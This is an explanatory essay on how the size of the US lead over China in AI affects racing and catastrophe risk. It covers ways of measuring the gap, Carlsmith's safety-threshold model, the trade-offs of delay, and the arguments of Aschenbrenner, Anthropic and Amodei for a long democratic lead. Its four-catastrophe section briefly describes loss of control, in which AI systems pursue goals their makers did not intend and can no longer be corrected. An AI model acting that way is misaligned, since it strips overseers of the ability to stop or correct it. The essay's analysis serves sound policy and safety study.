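# How the gap in AI progress between countries affects racing and the risk of catastrophe

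## What a national lead in AI is and how it could change the risk of catastrophe

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's. Analysts usually measure it in months. For example, if Chinese developers today reach the level that American developers reached eight months ago, the United States has an eight-month lead over China. The country ahead is called the leader and the country behind is called the follower. The frontier is the most capable AI that exists anywhere at a given time.

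The United States currently leads in AI, and China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories close to the frontier. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put the lead at several months at least. Officials in both countries describe AI as a strategic competition. The size of the lead also matters to people who worry about the technology itself, because it may affect how carefully the leading country develops AI. Many of them expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, and doubt that anyone yet knows how to build it safely.

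A country can lead in AI in several ways. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how well its own economy and state use AI, how much of the world runs on its technology, and how stable it stays through the economic upheaval. Anthropic ranks model capability highest, and this is what "lead" usually means, but it acknowledges that a country with somewhat weaker models could still win by putting them to use faster. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises questions that a lead measured in months doesn't answer: which capabilities the lead covers, how long it lasts, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

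Companies train the models, so a national lead is in practice the lead of a country's best company. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. An American company could be a year ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only two weeks ahead of a domestic rival, in which case the national lead would do little to relieve the pressure to hurry.

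Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if no rival were close. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it by motive instead, so that an actor races when its main aim is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task) before anyone else. The paper also holds that a race needs a finish line, which it identifies as a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. The difference matters because a government that believes in a finish line may accept great risks to cross it first, whereas one that doesn't can expect to catch up later.

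### How far ahead, and how fast

The size of a country's lead in AI is separate from how fast AI advances overall. The lead can grow because the leader speeds up or the follower slows down, and it can shrink because the leader slows down or the follower copies the leader. One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

| What happens | Gap | Progress at the frontier |
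|---|---|---|
| The leader speeds up | Wider | Faster |
| The follower slows down, say for want of chips | Wider | Unchanged at first; slower if the leader uses the room to take more care |
| The leader slows down | Narrower | Slower |
| The follower speeds up by copying | Narrower | Unchanged at first; faster if the leader hurries to stay ahead |

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and works at half speed for a year while the follower carries on as before. The lead shrinks to two months, and the frontier ends the year six months behind where it would have been. Suppose instead that the leader keeps its speed and a chip shortage halves the follower's. The lead grows to fourteen months, and the frontier is exactly where it would have been anyway. (Both sums assume that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. Since followers copy, it probably does.)

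People combine views on how fast the frontier should move and how large the gap should be in different ways. US President Donald Trump wants to keep the lead and opposes slowing; Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, would delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which would mean a slower frontier and probably a narrower gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slower frontier and a lead for the democracies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The two aims are in tension, and Kumari notes that Amodei acknowledges the size of the lead limits how far the democracies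 can pace by themselves.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. Mass-casualty misuse means someone uses AI to kill on a very large scale, for instance with an engineered pathogen. Great-power war could break out if one state attacked another to keep it from obtaining superior AI. Permanent tyranny is a regime that nobody can ever remove, because AI does the surveillance and enforcement that once required many people's cooperation. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord spoke of "a world in chains" and ranked it with extinction among the outcomes that could destroy humanity's potential for good.

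Writers use different thresholds for "catastrophic." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the word only to events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also distinguishes catastrophes caused by a decisive event from those that build up gradually, as many smaller disruptions weaken societies until an outside shock makes them collapse permanently.

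War does damage directly and also makes the other disasters more likely. Ord told Fitch that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century, and pointed out that the atomic bomb was developed during such a war.

The same lead can lower one of the four risks and raise another. For example, a wide lead might give the leader time to prevent loss of control but also frighten the follower into war. Anyone who calls a wide lead "safer" therefore needs to specify which risks it reduces.

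### The safety threshold

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes safe AI development with a deliberately simple model that puts AI capability on a single scale. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. Safe development requires keeping the capability frontier inside the safety range. The upper edge of that range is the safety threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely given present knowledge and institutions. Better methods of shaping an AI's motives and better defences against systems that misbehave both raise the threshold.

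Developers need three abilities to stay below the threshold. Safety progress raises the threshold, risk evaluation estimates where it lies and how close the next system will come to it, and capability restraint is the ability to stop or change direction when the next step would cross it. Carlsmith compares developers to explorers in a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is like a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, and risk evaluation is like a weak flashlight for finding it. Restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

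A country that pauses AI development while a rival continues uses up its lead. If the leader reaches the threshold eight months ahead of the follower, it can stop for about eight months to work on safety without losing first place. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead" and notes that the lead may be short if everyone is sprinting, even if their aim is to gain time for safety. If the follower is only one month behind, the leader would lose its position soon after stopping. It may then knowingly cross the threshold despite the danger, especially if it thinks it is the more careful of the two and expects the follower not to stop.

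The leader's restraint also doesn't bind the follower, which reaches the same level of capability eight months later. Unless the follower by then has better safety methods, is willing to stop too, or is under some outside constraint, it will create the danger that the leader avoided. Carlsmith observes that published safety research extends the range of capabilities that every developer can handle safely, so a leader that uses its lead for safety research but keeps the results secret protects mainly itself.

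The picture is simplified, as Carlsmith says. Capability has many dimensions, risk rises gradually rather than at a single threshold, and a developer that could build a system safely may still choose an unsafe way. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default would not draw a threshold at all. But the picture does show where a lead could matter for safety, which is in how much a developer would lose by holding back when it most needs to.

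### Delay and long-run risk

Long-run risk is the total chance of catastrophe over the whole course of AI development. Slowing the frontier can easily lower the near-term risk from new systems, but it lowers the long-run risk only if people use the extra time to learn or prepare. Otherwise, they face the same danger later. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. This argument assumes that people can change the odds of catastrophe, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accordingly rejects the image of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

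Waiting also carries risks, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a distinction that helps in weighing them. A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous state lasts. For instance, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, an example from EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A transition risk (or step risk) arises once, in the passage from one state to another, and the standard example is the creation of the first superintelligence. Hurrying reduces exposure to a state risk, but for a transition risk there is no general presumption in favour of haste or delay.

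The trade-off fits in one line. Let p(T) be the chance that the transition goes wrong if it comes after a delay of T years, and let h be the yearly state risk in the meantime, which a successful superintelligence would remove. The chance of surviving both is then

e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T)).

Waiting another year improves this chance only if p falls by more than h × (1 − p) that year. A fall larger than h is always enough. If p does not fall, waiting lowers the chance, because the transition risk stays the same while the state risk accumulates.

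In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001% a year, far less than a year of waiting would remove. Carlsmith assumes 0.1% a year for all existential risks other than AI, including human-made ones, and concludes that a delay of at least a few years would be worthwhile if the whole world could slow down together. These inputs are guesses, and McAleese's one point a year amounts to assuming that alignment would take fifty years to solve. Still, the yearly gain would have to be about ten times smaller before Carlsmith's background risk outweighed it.

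*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) favours shorter delays, mostly of months or a few years, because its calculation counts only people now alive, some of whom would die of age or disease during a delay. In Bostrom's model, very slow safety progress is usually a reason to wait less, because waiting then reduces the risk so little. The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire, including that the work may continue elsewhere, among less scrupulous developers or in less cooperative states.

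Rivalry creates its own state risk, which the simple formula leaves out. In every month that two hostile powers are close in AI progress and have dangerous systems within reach, one of them may attack, skip a safety test, or release a model that a terrorist can use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that several AI risks could materialize long after the first AGI. Slower progress at the frontier may therefore make the transition safer but prolong a dangerous standoff. Which effect is larger will depend partly on how tense the standoff is.

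### From the gap to the risk

The size of the gap could change these risks in five ways. One is that a longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work before the follower catches up. Another is by changing the temptation to cut corners, which is the focus of formal race models. Anthropic expects that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

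But a wide lead, or even the prospect of one, can also increase the risk of war by giving the other state a reason to attack first. If a state expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it may prefer to fight now rather than submit later.

The gap also affects how soon dangerous models spread. Chinese labs often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, including to remove their safeguards. The further behind the frontier these developers are, the longer everyone else has to prepare for a given capability before it becomes openly available. However, Anthropic notes that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models private.

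The fifth channel is whose values prevail. Anthropic fears automated repression under rules written by the Chinese Communist Party. Carlsmith agrees that safety advocates should not dismiss the threat of permanent authoritarianism, but also worries about any single country, democratic or not, gaining enough military dominance to impose its terms on other countries.

People weigh these channels differently and hold three main positions. Advocates of a long lead, including Anthropic, argue that it gives more time for safety work and keeps authoritarian governments from setting the rules for how the world uses AI. Opponents of racing, such as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that pursuing a lead is itself the danger, because it sacrifices safety for speed and makes rivals more likely to race. Others argue that rivals would sabotage or attack the leader's projects before it could secure a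 decisive lead.

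## How the gap between the United States and China is measured

Estimates of the American lead in circulation in June 2026 differed widely. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months, while Stanford University's annual survey of the field had found hardly any lead left. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) presented both estimates and called how fast China is catching up the biggest disagreement in AI security. Much of that disagreement comes from how analysts choose their tests and use the scores.

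### From scores to months

Analysts estimate the gap in months indirectly, using models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They line up the scores by date and work out how far apart in time the two countries reached the same level. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually mean the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast.

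Suppose the leader scores 120 today after gaining one point a month, and the follower scores 112. The leader stood at 112 eight months ago, so the backward-looking gap is eight months, whatever the follower does next. The forward-looking gap depends on the follower's speed. If the follower also gains one point a month, it needs eight months to reach 120. At two points a month it needs four, and at half a point it needs sixteen. In general,

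backward-looking gap = difference in scores ÷ leader's past speed

forward-looking gap = difference in scores ÷ follower's future speed

and the two agree only if the follower covers the stretch as fast as the leader did. The forward-looking gap is the one that limits how long a leader can pause, yet nearly all the published figures are backward-looking.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The estimates in months that other writers lean on most come from the research group Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 has 150. The method, item response theory, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark gets a difficulty d, the capability a model needs to score 50%,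 and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. A model of capability C should then score about

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

A computer finds the values of C, d and a that best fit all the recorded scores. The models don't all have to take the same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count.

Epoch AI converts the index into months by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and counting back to the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. It repeats this for every day since 2023. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

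Epoch's figure from autumn 2026 is narrower. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before. (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page dates the estimate to October 16. Some news reports have since presented it as a gap in general intelligence, which it isn't.) For general capability, two pieces from December 2026 give almost the same number as the old average: six and a half months in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* and six to seven in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

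Small choices of method can change estimates of the lag by a month or two, because the frontier advances in jumps. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a preliminary ECI of about 155.5, between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag was 5.3 months when counted from the weaker OpenAI model and 4.4 months from the stronger. Trend lines drawn through each country's record-setting models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

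Although Chinese models were "five months behind", they were projected to take longer than five months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had launched in April with an estimated ECI of 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, nearly eight months after Kimi K3's release and eleven months after Mythos Preview's. The forecast is uncertain, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

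The measured gap also depends on the treatment of statistical ties. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings, so a model with a slightly lower score could qualify. Requiring the open model to score higher outright would increase the lag to six months.

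### Why points and months do not convert at a fixed rate

The number of months a gap in ECI points represents depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability have improved by six points a year. A seven-point gap therefore equals six months at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one.

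A steady lag in months can look like a widening gap in points. A follower that stays six months behind trails by three points when the leader gains six points a year, and by seven when the leader gains fourteen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling of the pace to April 2024, so comparisons across that date need particular care. Neither unit suits every purpose, because points measure how much more the leader's models can do and months measure how much warning everyone else gets.

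### Stanford's 2.7 per cent

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares the two countries on the Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site converts these votes into Elo ratings. In March 2026, the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7%, and Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) summary concluded that the gap "has effectively closed."

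In an Elo system the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Voters would therefore prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The 2.7% figure is not a good measure of this modest edge, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would change it to 8.4%, but voters would still prefer the American model just as often.

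The Arena gap shrank sharply between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85% of the time. By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was within five points of the top American model, so each would win about half the time. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) maintains that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work at the time.

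Both can be true, since the Arena records which answer people prefer, and on many everyday prompts they can like a weaker model's answer as much as a stronger one's. Stanford HAI itself warns that preferences may not track correctness and that developers can raise their standing by training on Arena-style data. Arena scores are also close among the American companies. Anthropic led OpenAI by only 22 points in March 2026, and the top fifteen models were all within about 46 points of each other.

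The 39-point gap is equivalent to roughly five months of progress by the top American models, whose highest rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. Although Stanford called the gap closed, this rough estimate is within a couple of months of Epoch's average.

A later headline figure has a related weakness. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an October 2026 finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap on a test called LiveBench had fallen from 15% early in the year to 3%, with DeepSeek at 81.1 and Anthropic at 83.4. Scores on the test can't exceed 100, so the gap has to shrink as both sides approach that limit, even if the stronger model extends its lead on problems too hard for the test to include.

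### The Artificial Analysis scores

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines evaluations chosen for their economic usefulness. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in mid-August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points, while the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had 60 each. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The gap had apparently grown from three points to eighteen within three months.

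Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up, and that the American companies had also released much stronger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is presumably no worse than Kimi K3, yet it scores thirteen points lower than Kimi K3 did in August, so the scale must have shifted a good deal. The figures of three and eighteen shouldn't be compared until the August models are scored under the November method, which is the only way to show how much of the change was real.

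The index can also give a different gap from Epoch's for the same model. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. scaling01 pointed out that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis weighting. Chinese developers have concentrated their effort on these two kinds of task. scaling01 reads the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability, which seems fair.

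### Where the estimates go wrong

Analysts date models by public release, but a company has its model before the public does. If each country's companies hold finished models back for some time, then

true gap = measured gap + American delay − Chinese delay.

Delays between finishing a model and releasing it would not distort the measured gap if they were equal in both countries, but they do not seem to be. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, but the public first got a model with about the same ECI score, Fable 5, in June, about three and a half months later. The February version may not have been identical to the one that Anthropic announced in April. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American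 lead to account for the difference in delays, which brings the lead to eight or nine months.

The release-date bias can change over time. If American companies begin to test their models for longer before release, the measured gap will shrink even though Chinese laboratories are no closer to catching up. Anyone who uses the public measurements to decide whether the United States has a large enough lead to do more safety testing will then mistake the effect of longer testing for a real loss of that lead.

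Developers also train their models to do well on the benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes the same pattern in Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026, which was about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, seven months behind on a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on a test of common sense. But GLM-5.2 beat OpenAI's two-month-old GPT-5.5 on a new exam of office work that it could not have been trained for, so training to the test explains only some of the apparent catching up.

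Evaluators' choices can instead make the gap look larger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, although DeepSeek's own report suggested near parity. Interconnects objects that CAISI's selection of tests, one of them private to CAISI, strongly influenced the result. It adds that both CAISI and Epoch run models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. A model that depends heavily on such tools will look worse than it is in practice.

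A single number for the gap also averages over skills in which the gap varies widely. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly level with the best American models in mathematics but much closer to the older GPT-5 in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. Kimi K3 led a leaderboard for designing web pages when it was released. But scaling01 reports that it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so it was more than seven months behind the frontier in that skill.

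Many estimates use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI considers the two gaps very similar, because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight. The proxy is becoming less accurate. In March 2026, the best Chinese model on the Arena was closed and scored ten points above the best open-weight model, which was also Chinese. Z.ai also withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time after announcing it, so even a model that ends up open can count as Chinese progress some weeks before it counts as open-weight progress. If Chinese companies increasingly keep the weights of their best models private, open-weight estimates will overstate the American lead.

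Coverage of a study by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how easily the two are confused. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents the study as evidence about China, but the study is about Chinese open-weight models. It estimated that they were four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag behind the frontier |
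|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed, general ability | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
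| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, general ability | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American, allowing for unreleased models | 8 to 9 months |

These estimates vary widely, even though much policy depends on them. None puts China level with the United States, and only Epoch's early maximum puts it as much as a year behind. For the best systems that exist, released or not, a gap of about eight or nine months looks more likely than four, because the release-date bias and training towards benchmarks both make China look closer than it is. Including closed Chinese models narrows the gap, but on the Arena, at least, by only ten points.

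### What patents, money and adoption measure

Some of the figures people cite measure patents, papers and investment rather than model capability. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%. China also published more than twice as many AI papers as the United States. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than twenty times the disclosed Chinese figure, but that comparison leaves out much of Chinese state spending.

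Patent and paper counts measure research output, most of which has little to do with the frontier. Investment is an input that may or may not produce better models, and adoption measures how widely a country uses the models it has. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American debate bundles all of these measures together with model capability, so that whatever the benchmarks show, someone can point to another field in which China seems to be winning.

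### Which measure suits which risk

When the concern is loss of control, a lead matters because it provides time, so the relevant measure is the forward-looking gap between the two countries' best internal models, especially in the skills that speed up AI research. Nobody outside the companies can observe this gap. The closest substitute is the ECI estimates, corrected for release dates and combined with a forecast of how fast the follower will progress.

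For mass-casualty misuse, the open-weight lag is the right measure and not just a stand-in for China's lag, because terrorists can use only the models they can get. The lag should be measured on the relevant dangerous skill rather than general ability, and Barry's estimate does this for cybersecurity. Using public release dates is less of a problem here, because outsiders usually begin to prepare when they first see what a new model can do.

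Benchmarks are least useful for judging the risks of war and domination. They measure what one copy of a model can do, not how many copies a country can run or how well it uses them, so data on chips and adoption matter more for these risks. A state deciding whether to attack will also act on the gap it believes exists, and that belief may come from a headline reporting a 2.7% gap.

Public leaderboards are a poor guide to who is really ahead, but they may be a better guide to how much pressure developers feel to hurry and cut corners, because investors and rival companies watch them. According to Interconnects, a high place on the Artificial Analysis index directly moves Z.ai's share price.

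## The case for a long democratic lead

An American lead of eight or nine months is too short for the people who think a lead makes AI safer. They want the United States and its allies to be one or two years ahead of China by the time AI becomes dangerous. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone will build dangerous AI. If the democracies stop, authoritarian states will go on without them.
2. Whoever builds the most capable AI first will have the most say in how the world uses it, and that had better be a democracy.
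3. A developer with a rival close behind can't afford to be careful, whereas a developer with a margin can.
4. Widening the democracies' margin therefore makes a catastrophe less likely.

The claim about who sets the rules mainly concerns permanent tyranny, and it would be a reason to want a democratic lead even if everyone knew how to keep AI under control. The claim about margins mainly concerns loss of control and doesn't depend on democracy, since a cautious autocracy with a wide margin could also take its time. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the leader will use some of its margin for safety. A company with time to spare may prefer to use it to get further ahead.

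The position has supporters outside the AI companies. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* describes a report by Bill Drexel for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Drexel argues that only a clear American lead will ensure a safe future.

### Aschenbrenner's margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out most of this argument in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. During this period, the leader may need to pause for perhaps six months to make sure it can control what it is building, or move much of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

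A leader that is two years ahead can delay for six months and still be eighteen months ahead. If it were only two months ahead, the same delay would put it four months behind, and Aschenbrenner expects it would keep racing instead, whatever dangers it saw.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide the same safety. If a few months' lead is enough to dominate others, each side has a strong motive to break the treaty in secret, and knows that the other side does too. He therefore wants the United States to secure its lead first and negotiate afterwards. Once China could see that it would lose, the United States would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on its spread.

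His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons and got help with nuclear energy. The precedent is weaker than it sounds because the United States did not impose the regime on a defeated rival. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and had helped draft the text.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

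In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they act soon.

The argument starts with compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. American and allied companies make the best chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Better algorithms can make up for some of the shortage, but finding them requires experiments, which also use compute. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to lead to an advantage in algorithms. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models.

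In the first scenario, the United States has closed these routes. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American laboratory makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. The democracies use that time to write the rules for advanced AI and fix weaknesses in their computer networks. Anthropic also thinks Beijing would be more willing to cooperate on safety with a rival that was far ahead.

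In the second scenario, the routes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across the poorer half of the world. The gap in model capability in this scenario is close to the actual gap in 2026.

Anthropic illustrates the stakes of being first with its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities.

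Anthropic recommends that the United States tighten its controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres; restrict Chinese access to American models and punish distillation; and promote exports of American AI. All three measures would also help Anthropic compete with cheaper Chinese rivals, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it. A more serious weakness is that none of them would require American companies to use any of the longer lead to work on safety.

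### The lead as a limit on pacing

Amodei addressed that omission in a September 2026 essay that called for pacing. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes its central claim, which is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. So he wants the democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", and Kumari reports that he thinks chip controls and better security could widen it over the next three to five years.

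Some arithmetic shows how tight the limit is. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction s of the follower's. It loses 1 − s months of lead every month, so the follower draws level after

L ÷ (1 − s) months.

A country with an eight-month lead can stop completely for eight months, work at half speed for 16, or work at three-quarters speed for 32 before losing its lead. A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the frontier still ends up eight months behind where it would otherwise have been.

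Amodei hopes that pacing will gain an extra year or two for work on alignment. The present lead is too short for that, even if the democracies use up all of it, so either they must first lengthen the lead or China must slow down too. The 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's paper would just cover the year or two that Amodei wants.

In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises his argument that stricter export controls would preserve the lead, giving companies room to develop their models more carefully.

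Anthropic had meanwhile put off training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this delay "very substantial", since the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over its American rivals, but the national lead doesn't shrink as long as another American company is equally far along.

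In September, Amodei suggested pacing AI development by either capping the compute that companies spend on making models more capable or blocking models that pass a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer. It should also use up less of the lead, since a company whose safeguards are ready doesn't have to wait.

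In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the three export-control bills that Amodei backs but considers the American lead safer than Amodei does. He also asks Amodei whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. The answer matters because, if rivals are the only obstacle to a pause, a reliable agreement with China would remove that obstacle. But Amodei also objects to a pause because it would delay AI's benefits and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

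### Winning as the goal

Those who hold the prevailing view in the US government also fear a Chinese lead, but they don't share the plan to use an American lead to slow down. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported that Trump thought winning would itself help address the risks. He acknowledged that the government could "put guardrails" on AI but didn't name any. KPBS reported that a day later he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

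David Sacks was less hostile to slowing down, at least if the companies did it themselves. According to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, he told them to go ahead but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. This is a fair reply to a company that could slow down alone and chooses not to. It doesn't help a company that would lose its place to a domestic competitor, which is why Amodei wants the government to help companies slow down together.

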